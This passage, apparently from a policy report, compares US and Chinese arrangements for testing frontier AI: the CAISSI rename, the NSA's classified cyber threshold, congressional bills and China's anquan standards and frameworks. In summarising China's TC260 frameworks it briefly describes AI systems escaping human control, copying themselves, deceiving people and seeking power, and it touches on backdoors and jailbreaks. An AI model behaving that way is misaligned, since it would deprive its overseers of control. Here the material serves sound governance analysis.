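CAISSI's mandate is much less open to dispute, because its six tasks have barely changed from the 2025 text. "SI" replaces "AI", and two tasks that used to mention NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which does much of the agency's work on computer security, now refer to "NIST staff". The second edit could predate the new name. The page's news list still calls the institute CAISI in an item about its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model.

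### From "artificial" to "super" intelligence

The new initials come from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. It directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the instruction covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not statutes, which only Congress can change.

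In the AI industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. Trump's order instead defines Super Intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that rank job applicants fit that definition, so federal officials have to call them Super Intelligence, although their legal position is the same as before.

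In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for a privacy professionals' association, Dickey likewise found that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged "for now". That could change, because Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the president also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. CAISSI's mandate covers "SI systems", and under the present definition it has the same scope as in 2025. If the adviser proposed the industry's meaning and the government adopted it for NIST, CAISSI's work would shrink to machines that outperform people at almost everything.

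Agencies changed their vocabulary quickly but unevenly. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still has its original publication date, but staff last edited it on 30 September, the day after the order. Giella found that the State Department's page on its AI supply-chain initiative used both the old and new terms. At the Energy Department, six of the 12 research projects in an announcement about Super Intelligence had "AI" in their names.

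California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said Congress would not use the new term either, except for a model at or near true superintelligence. A company that deals with federal agencies, California and Congress may have to use two terms for the same product.

This episode is a fairly clean test of what changing a word does by itself, because officials replaced the term across the federal government but kept its definition. The institute's tasks stayed the same. The test is limited, though, because Trump's order made the two terms synonyms, so the change could not move a legal boundary. Replacing "safety" with "security" is riskier because people already attach different meanings to those words.

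### Mythos and the change of policy in 2026

Until spring 2026, the Trump administration mostly tried to remove rules on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, told agencies in December to challenge state AI laws, and recommended in March 2026 that Congress adopt a single national standard. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes the June order as the administration's first direct engagement with evaluating frontier models before release.

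NIST had already been testing AI models before June, when the president set up a process in which an intelligence agency would make the central decision. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI let NIST receive major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for informing the public about the tests.

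The most likely trigger was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic said the model was far better at hacking than earlier models and withheld it from general release. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

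The June order does not mention Mythos, so Mythos's influence on it has to be inferred. The timing fits, since Trump signed the order on 2 June. The order also singles out the ability that had worried Anthropic, and its plan to give "trusted partners" early access so they can strengthen their defences closely resembles Project Glasswing. It leaves out biological weapons, which were already in the institute's mandate and which an administration worried about AI in general would have had little reason to omit.

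### Section 3 of the June order

The order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, number 14409. Its opening section rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and says that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. Section 3 turns this into a procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA (acting for the Defense Department) and CISA (acting for Homeland Security) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests, for "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models".
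2. The NSA director determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that description.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

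The threshold depends only on a model's cyber capability. The order sets no minimum amount of computing power, unlike the EU's AI Act, and requires no evidence that anyone has misused the model.

Different officials take part in designing the process and in the NSA director's decision:

| Body or official | Designing the tests and the framework | Deciding when a model is "covered" |
|---|---|---|
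| NSA | Joint lead | Its director decides |
| CISA | Joint lead | Its director advises |
| Treasury | Joint lead | Not mentioned |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises | Advises |
| President's science adviser | Advises | Advises |
| NIST | Its director advises, for the Commerce Department | Not mentioned |

NIST had chaired the government's joint testing of AI for national security since 2024, with the NSA as a member. The order reversed that relationship for the cyber threshold, and the NSA director may still consult NIST but doesn't have to.

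The wording leaves unclear whether the director sets only the threshold or also decides which models meet it. "Such a determination" most naturally refers to the threshold, and a separate clause leaves it to "the Federal Government" to determine whether a particular model meets the designation. Ropes & Gray, however, reads the director's role as making the final determination. The difference may be small in practice, because whoever sets a secret threshold and helps run the secret tests is well placed to judge which models have crossed it.

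The 30-day period comes before the planned release to trusted partners, and the public may have to wait longer. Section 3 provides no way to extend the period or block the release, even if the NSA finds something alarming on the thirtieth day. Under a final clause, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model.

The rest of the order spreads defensive work among other agencies. CISA issues binding directives on the cybersecurity of civilian federal systems and helps bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse in which companies and agencies work together to find and confirm software flaws and distribute fixes. CISA can set some rules and respond to incidents, while the NSA's role is limited to information and testing. Participation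 is voluntary throughout for developers of frontier models.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sees the order as a shift from AI safety to AI security. Its example of safety is alignment with human values, and its example of security is protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. But the first half of the order mostly protects computers in general, and section 3 selects models based on the damage they could do to other people's systems. Britain's 2023 definitions would have put misusing models to cause such damage under safety, but the American order calls it security.

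Three days later Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum on the government's own use of AI for national security. It requires such systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Safety engineers would recognise all four properties. Intelligence and defence agencies thus have to avoid losing control of the AI they use, but the June order does not provide for testing for loss of control in the models that companies sell to everyone else.

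### Two models under the order

Suppose two American companies finish new models in the same week. The first model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs that exploit them, but is weak in biology. The second is poor at hacking but can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen.

| Question | Hacking model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|
| Can it be a "covered frontier model"? | Yes, if it passes the secret cyber threshold | No |
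| Who sets the threshold? | The NSA director | Nobody, under this order |
| Who may test it? | The NSA and other agencies under the framework; CAISSI under its own agreements | CAISSI under its own agreements, with help from other agencies |
| Are the tests secret? | The benchmark is classified | CAISSI leads unclassified tests |
| Must the company cooperate? | No | No |
| Can the tester block the release? | No | No |

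The biology model would still face some testing. CAISSI's second task includes biosecurity, and through TRAINS the institute can call on the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department's laboratories. But its mandate lets it lead only unclassified tests. If a good test required secret knowledge of biological weapons, the institute would have to work with an agency that could run one. The June order provides that kind of classified process for hacking but not for biology.

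For the largest general-purpose models, the gap may be smaller than the example suggests, because a model that leads in biology will often be good at programming and hacking too, and could become a covered model for its cyber skills. The access clause does not limit the government to cyber tests, so an agency with access could also ask about pathogens if the terms agreed with the developer allowed it. The criterion is weakest for specialised biological models, which may be dangerous even if they perform badly on every hacking test.

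### The unpublished framework

The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House declined to publish the result. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified and that the framework document was unclassified but not public. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the terms of the government programme than most of the public or any smaller competitor.

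Later that month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was discussing tests with commercial developers, and he linked this approach to a White House directive on adopting AI, according to Bennet (2026), in *Tim Kosiba*. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that Kosiba would not name the companies taking part. The aim in that headline goes well beyond the order's category of covered models. The agency may need to look at many models to know which ones qualify, but the order leaves it to developers to ask.

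By December the arrangement looked less voluntary than it had in the June text. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not establish why officials kept it quiet.

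The report doesn't name the models or explain what "rejected" meant. A company might have withdrawn a release because it found the evidence convincing, or because it feared losing government contracts. There is other evidence of pressure. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider this alongside the voluntary order. Ropes & Gray's analysis of the order had also warned that voluntary arrangements can become mandatory in practice once most competitors join, since a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation.

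Section 3's ban on compulsory licensing protects companies less than it seems to. It only prevents officials from using section 3 as authority for such licensing, and another provision of the order expressly preserves agencies' existing authority. A developer who receives an urgent call from the NSA may also comply without asking which statute applies.

### The institute's officials and the intelligence chief

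NIST's institute has a place in the testing framework despite its weak position in the June order. Three of its senior officials may soon report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the plan, citing a 12 October report by the news website The Information. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the institute's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

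According to the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute about six months earlier, which would have been around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The Commerce Department had therefore begun to share control of the institute before Trump signed the June order.

The change would move three people's reporting lines, and the report does not mention a new legal mandate or host body. It could still matter for the cyber threshold, because the NSA director has to consult Kratsios and Cairncross, among others, but not NIST. Through those two officials, the institute's specialists could influence a decision in which their own agency has no guaranteed say. The specialists would also depend more directly on White House officials who want the American AI industry to grow.

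Early in October, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI body, the Super Intelligence Task Force. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that this gave Clayton a leading role in broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. The director oversees the country's intelligence agencies, including the NSA. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI "almost certainly" contributed to the choice, which is plausible but is one journalist's inference.

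Britain also moved its AI institute closer to the head of government in 2026, but to the Cabinet Office. The American president gave the coordinating job to an intelligence chief, whose portfolio now includes the economic effects of AI as well as its dangers. An intelligence chief may notice a foreign threat quickly, but there is less reason to expect one to have special knowledge of hiring software or consumer products.

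### Arguments for and against the NSA's role

Supporters of the NSA's role can point to the encryption scare of late 2026. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the institute that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Officials feared that China could steal this work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

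Few civilian regulators could have judged such a report. The NSA employs codebreakers, has classified tools and knows which government systems depend on which codes. In early December it issued a public warning and specific guidance for companies. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models and handle a crisis of this kind.

The claim is convincing for encryption but too broad for AI as a whole. NIST's institute had already found vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. The Energy Department's laboratories know more about nuclear weapons, and health scientists know more about pathogens, which is why TRAINS was set up as a group of agencies with different knowledge.

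There is also a good argument for keeping some tests secret. If the government published a list of hacking tasks, a hostile state could learn which attacks American systems are least able to resist, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. These reasons apply to the contents of the tests, and perhaps to the threshold. They are much weaker reasons for withholding the unclassified framework, which could explain how companies join, who reviews a result and how companies can object.

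That secrecy affects developers first. Ropes & Gray points out that they may not know in advance whether a model will qualify, and that the criteria aren't subject to the public comment that usually accompanies federal standards. A civilian body such as NIST would normally publish a draft and respond to criticism from companies and researchers. Outsiders can't tell whether the NSA's threshold is too strict, too lenient or unrelated to actual attacks.

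Foreign companies have another reason to stay away, because their governments may object if they give an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency. Ropes & Gray thinks this could drive American and foreign AI industries apart. Choosing trusted partners may also favour some businesses, since early users of a powerful model get a head start on their competitors.

The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because a model that finds software flaws is valuable to both its codebreakers and its defenders. The codebreakers can use a new flaw against a foreign target until it is repaired, while the defenders want everyone to repair it. The clearinghouse may help, because it brings in the Treasury, CISA and private companies and is responsible for distributing repairs. But the Congressional Research Service warns that collecting details of models and cyber threats in federal systems could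 attract attackers.

Even with perfect secrecy and no conflict of interest, the NSA's mandate in the June order would be narrow. The Congressional Research Service lists three ways the process could miss dangerous models: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short. Moving the process to NIST would solve none of these problems, but it would make the criteria easier for outsiders to criticise, which would give Congress a better chance of noticing that the criteria omit biology.

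### Bills for a body in the Commerce Department

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put AI testing on a firmer legal basis. A Republican staff site of the House science committee published a draft in June 2026, two weeks after the president's order. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST. A clerical clause at the end still calls it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI's name at the time.

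Its director would test frontier systems for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Unlike CAISSI's mandate, the bill covers both classified and unclassified tests, so the biology model in the example could receive a classified evaluation led by NIST. The director would have to consult AI developers and other outsiders on a definition of a "covered frontier system" and publish it within 180 days. The NSA's corresponding threshold for covered models is secret.

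The bill's security tasks include work on jailbreaks, theft of models and tampering. The subjects it lists for standards include robustness and interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), and safety researchers work on both. A centre with "security" in its name could therefore do a good deal of safety research, as Britain's does.

The centre would have no power to regulate. Companies would take part voluntarily, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information they provided to regulate the related activity. If testers discovered that a model helped novices make a nerve agent, they could warn the company and advise the National Security Council, but a regulator would need separate evidence to act. The bill authorises $20 million a year and up to 15 specially paid experts. The centre would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

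Three stronger proposals would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. *Transformer* (December 2026), a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, and none would override stricter state laws. They differ in how they would control developers:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill would create the regulator without binding federal safety standards.
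- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **SAFE AI Act.** This discussion draft, which has one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

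Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, a company could be liable for an accident even if nobody had attacked the model or intended harm. This would be a larger change than renaming an institute, because it would give developers a financial reason to prevent the unintended behaviour that the June order does not cover.

Courts, companies and the public could challenge a regulator in the Commerce Department more easily than an intelligence agency. But the regulator would have its own conflict of interest, because the department promotes American business and CAISSI's present mandate includes resisting foreign rules and securing American dominance of standards. The regulator might have to block a company's best model while other Commerce officials helped sell that company's products abroad. It would also still need the NSA's help with classified cyber tests, which TRAINS already provides a way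 to arrange.

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, so even if it passed immediately, the voluntary framework and the agencies' existing powers would remain in place until about mid-2028.

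## One word and a lead internet regulator: China

China's government has needed fewer transfers of responsibility for AI than the United States, where a president had to sign an order to give an intelligence agency the leading role in testing AI for hacking skills. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which has policed online content since 2014, also took the lead on generative AI. Its mandate covers anquan, a word that means both safety and security. The term already covered censorship, hacking and data leaks, and officials have since added AI systems that help people make weapons or that escape human control.

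### What officials put under anquan

Chinese policy documents treat the different kinds of anquan as parts of one subject. President Xi Jinping's "holistic" concept of national security, which dates from 2014, covers the economy, culture, technology, the environment and nuclear matters as well as defence. Its foundation is political security, which means above all the Communist Party's hold on power. Under this concept, a computer virus, a banned slogan and a reactor leak can all threaten national anquan, so officials can count a runaway AI system as another threat without needing a new theory.

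The same pattern appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the first of three voluntary frameworks from the national cybersecurity standards committee. One passage lists what AI-generated content can harm, including "the safety of citizens' lives and property, national security, ideological security". The official English translation switches from "safety" to "security" after the first item, but the Chinese text uses *anquan* for all three.

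Shorter phrases give a translator less to go on. Both English versions of each phrase below are correct.

| Chinese phrase | With "safety" | With "security" | Where officials used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 确保安全 | ensure safety | ensure security | First principle of TC260's frameworks |
| 服务安全基本要求 | basic safety requirements for services | basic security requirements for services | National standard on generative AI, 2025 |
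| 高水平安全 | high-level safety | high-level security | Planning agency, July 2026 |
| 全生命周期的安全标准 | safety standards for the whole life cycle | security standards for the whole life cycle | Planning agency, November 2026 |

The official who used the last phrase apparently meant it to cover both errors and intruders, because he also wanted developers to disclose risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

Chinese specialists still distinguish between kinds of anquan when they need to. In January 2026 CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI anquan governance. It finds that AI risks take more varied forms than those in the older fields of network anquan and data anquan, that defences are still experimental, that testing is harder, and that traditional management methods fit badly. An American could make the same four points to argue for a separate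 AI safety institute.

### Who can do what

The CAC is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, so it answers to the Party leadership as well as the government. In 2023 it and six other bodies issued the binding Interim Measures for generative AI services. TC260 supplies the technical detail. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* describes the committee's requirements, then in draft, as supporting documents that make the Measures more specific and practical.

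| Body | What it can do about AI risk | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Issue binding rules, receive filings from companies, order corrections | Public-facing services, content, data |
| TC260 | Write standards and voluntary frameworks | Most kinds of anquan, in technical detail |
| CNCERT, the computer emergency centre | Coordinate responses to cyberattacks | Networks |
| Industry ministry | Set industry standards, oversee telecoms, run institutes that test models | Industrial growth, technical reliability |
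| Science ministry | Fund research, set rules for ethics reviews | Research conduct |
| Planning agency | Plan development, promote legislation | Growth, jobs |
| CnAISDA | Represent China abroad, advise the government | Catastrophic risks from frontier models |

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls the CAC the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI, and places both TC260 and CNCERT under it. The other ministries also shape AI standards and rules. In March 2026 the industry ministry asked for comments on plans for 121 industry standards, according to a headline in National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). One plan concerned anquan requirements for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies issued rules that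 require ethics reviews for some research, including work on highly autonomous decision systems where people's safety is at stake.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is the only body in the table whose main concern is catastrophic risk, but it has no formal power over any company. Its founders launched it in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Its English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, which translates as "China AI Development and Anquan Research Network", reverses the order.

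In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association mainly represents China in international discussions. It is a network of existing organisations centred on Tsinghua University, and it shares the university's premises. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. The association does not test models itself, but some of its members do, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests look for outputs ranging from answers that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues could not always tell how good these tests were.

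A network avoids favouring one institution, but it also leaves nobody with a duty to test. The association may also lose its role abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that a new world AI organisation promoted by China would replace it as the country's main body for AI safety diplomacy, while the CAC kept control at home.

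### The standard behind a chatbot's registration

The clearest example of the CAC's system is a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). Its drafters included CNCERT, several universities, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei. The full Chinese title begins with "cybersecurity technology". As with TC260's document of February 2024, the drafters used "security" in their English title, while the American translators used "safety" because the translators thought the text was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems.

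An appendix lists 31 risks, and neither English word describes them well:

| Category | Risks | Fewest test questions allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 | Inciting people to subvert state power |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Bias against people from a certain region |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Invading someone's privacy |
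| Technical failure in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Of the 31 risks, the 17 in the first two categories concern harmful content, seven concern rights, five concern commerce and two concern technical failure. An engineer listing a chatbot's safety problems would probably start with the two technical failure risks.

The first category covers more than politics, though. Three of its eight risks are direct harms to the state: subversion, damage to national security or the national image, and separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, which American companies also try to keep out of their chatbots' answers. How political the category is in practice depends on how testers interpret it.

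Suppose a company wants to launch a chatbot. For its assessment it prepares four things:

1. **A keyword library** of at least 10,000 terms, updated weekly. It has to cover the 17 content risks, but no others.
2. **A bank of at least 2,000 questions** on all 31 risks, updated monthly. Each content risk needs at least 50 questions and each other risk at least 20. These minimums, which give the figures in the table, add up to 1,130. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870.
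3. **At least 500 questions the model should refuse**, again covering the 17 content risks.
4. **At least 500 questions the model should answer**, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health.

People then check the model's answers to at least 1,000 questions sampled from the large bank, and software checks at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. In samples of at least 300 questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every question about China. When a model does answer such questions, its answers must still be acceptable, so passing requires approved answers as well as refusals.

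The 90% pass mark applies to the whole sample, not to each category, so a model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. If the company includes only the minimum of 40 questions on technical failure in a bank of 2,000, a typical sample will contain about 20 of them. The model could get all 20 wrong and still pass with 80 other bad answers. It would fail if it got every question on "core socialist values" wrong, because the minimum of 400 questions would put about 200 in the sample.

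Under Qi and colleagues' mathematical framework, this is a safety test because it measures an average failure rate. The standard also has security requirements. Companies must look for backdoors, keep the training system separate from the one that serves users, and monitor inputs for attacks. To check defenses against these attacks, assessors read the company's plans and logs, but the standard does not require them to attack the model.

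The pathogen jailbreak described earlier would have little effect on the result. No listed risk mentions biological weapons, so a tester would have to place the dangerous answer under a broader heading, such as harm to another person's health or other illegal content. It would then count as one of the 100 errors allowed.

### From a recommended standard to a condition of launch

The T in the standard's official number, GB/T 45654-2025, means that it is a recommended standard, but the CAC's filing system gives it force. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing and registration, mainly for services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". In practice, a company that offers its own model to the public files it, while one that builds an app on an already filed model completes a simpler registration. Researchers at the China Media Project,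 which studies Chinese media and political language, say that a model must be filed with the CAC and pass its standards before it can legally launch in China.

The CAC therefore has three of the four powers that make up ownership of a risk, even before a service has caused any incident: it has access to information, sets rules and decides what companies must test. The standard's American translators doubted that officials could enforce its stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they release new models.

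The filing trigger also leaves a gap. It depends on a service's influence on public opinion, and the standard defines a generative AI service as one offered to the public. A laboratory that used a powerful model only for its own research would have nothing to file, even if the model tried to escape its operators' control. TC260's first framework recommended registering AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or in certain industries. That would be closer to the EU's approach and would cover some models not offered to the public.

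### Three versions of TC260's framework

TC260's frameworks cover the frontier risks that the filing standard leaves out. Companies do not have to follow them. The second version, from September 2025, went considerably further than the first:

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | In the technology itself, and in its uses | Adds wider effects on jobs, resources and social order |
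| Weapons | AI may help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Also explains that training data may contain such knowledge and that search tools may help terrorists find it |
| Open models | Flaws in one model can spread to others built on it | Discusses open models by name and warns that criminals can train "malicious models" from them |
| Loss of control | Last item in the list of ethical risks | A governing principle, with emergency shutdown measures |
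| Severity | Recommends grading AI systems | Defines five levels of risk |

Version 1.0 already described a loss of control in which an AI system would copy itself, become self-aware and seek power over people. But its countermeasures for ethical risks covered discrimination and emergency controls for important sectors, and included no specific measures for a system that resisted control.

Version 2.0 proposed "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations and required that people keep the final decision at critical stages. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the framework's statement that sudden leaps in machine intelligence "cannot be excluded". Officials would set the level of risk based on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the levels,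 from "low" to "extremely serious".

The section on open models is weaker. Its countermeasure is to better assess how flaws spread from one model to the next, an approach Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. It would do little to stop a criminal from downloading a model and removing its safeguards. This gap matters more for China than for most countries because Chinese companies publish many of their best models. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) cites a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In that study, China accounted for 17.1% of open-model downloads over the past year and the United States for 15.8%.

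"Loss of control" (*shikong*) also needs care in translation, because Version 2.0 uses it both for AI systems that escape human direction and for knowledge of weapons that spreads beyond official control. The second is a form of misuse, so a Chinese and an American official could agree to work on loss of control and bring different experts. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. The glossary starts from the ordinary meaning of control and distinguishes between a thing no longer working as intended and people no longer being able to manage it.

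The committee released a third version in September 2026. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and repeatedly improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology will outrun people's ability to predict and control it. It also warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that dangers are spreading from computer networks into the physical world. A new appendix sets out how to manage the risks of AI agents.

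All three versions came out during China's annual cybersecurity week, the latest at its opening in Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Chinese officials have discussed loss of control at a cybersecurity event every year since 2024, while British ministers are still considering whether to put it into a cybersecurity law.

### Legal changes in 2026

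An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and "anquan supervision". The article adds AI to a law that the CAC already leads in applying, but sets no test and creates no new regulator.

A separate AI law may follow. In July a spokesman for the planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised to speed up work on one. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports that he wanted to balance "high-quality development" with "high-level anquan", so that AI could advance both quickly and steadily. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of department at the agency, also promised faster legislation, along with anquan standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI, according to ifeng.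 Companies would get transition periods and sector-specific regulatory sandboxes. In return they would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities themselves.

The planning agency can promote a law but cannot pass one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the next day that China still had no unified national law on AI. The agency's main job is economic development, so if it shapes the law, the CAC may have to share control of AI with a body that cares less about what chatbots say and more about how quickly factories adopt them. Wang's remarks, as ifeng reports them, do not settle who would enforce the law.

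Courts have begun to sort AI risks by how autonomous a system is and whether it is part of a physical machine. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court decided that a provider of generative AI software is liable only if it was at fault. Under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care, relative to users, as their systems become more autonomous. The standard is stricter for AI built into physical machines such as robots. Judges who follow this guidance will not have to decide which kind of anquan is involved.

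### Does the broad word help or hurt?

On one reading of this record, a broad word makes it easier to add new dangers to a system that already works. The CAC's standards committee added loss of control to a list that it revised every year. Nobody in China had to found a new ministry or argue over whether the risk belonged to safety or security. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. In January 2025, four months after the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, which covered labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October. Ten days after releasing version 2.0 of the framework, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

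Chinese experts close to this work also describe a real change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that version 2.0 of the framework went beyond familiar topics like "harmful content" to cover humanity's long-term survival. He wrote that the framework should protect that survival as well as national security and social stability, three subjects that English-language debates normally treat separately.

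The weakness of this reading is that the quickest results concerned labels, which help officials control content. China has yet to show that it can turn anquan guidance into rules as quickly for weapons or loss of control.

The opposite reading is that political control crowds out the word's other meanings. The China Media Project makes this case with sample questions that one of the standard's main drafting bodies helped to write and that their sellers marketed as a supplement to the standard. The samples give the standard's general categories a political meaning, treating advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

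The project's researchers also asked three approved Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek praised government policy and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some, but also recommended government initiatives. This is good evidence that censorship affects the models' answers, although three answers are too few to show how often it happens. It is weaker evidence of crowding out, because a company can both censor its chatbot and test it for biological dangers.

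The history of the filing standard supports the second reading better. TC260 based the standard on its own technical document of February 2024, in which it told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI's use in making malware and biological or chemical weapons. None of these dangers is among the 31 risks listed in the 2025 standard, which companies must meet before a launch, while frontier risks became more prominent in the voluntary frameworks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese AI safety pledge in December 2024 contributed to the filing standard, according to the China Media Project, so the omission can't be due to ignorance of the subject.

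Political control may not fully explain China's approach to regulating AI. Sheehan and Singer find that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of the country's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as lesser factors. But Singer and colleagues think Chinese leaders' immediate priority has been growth through AI, and compulsory tests for frontier risks would slow the companies expected to deliver it. The two explanations are compatible, since the Party accepts slower growth where its own authority is at stake and hesitates to regulate elsewhere.

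The Chinese word anquan covers both safety and security, so the drafters could have added a 32nd risk, on biological weapons, without stretching its meaning.

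## Placing an institute inside an existing body: France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

The governments of France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada set up their AI institutes between February 2024 and January 2025, and put each one inside or under existing bodies. None of the institutes can make a company hand over a model for testing. They also can't stop a company from launching a chatbot, which China's internet regulator can do.

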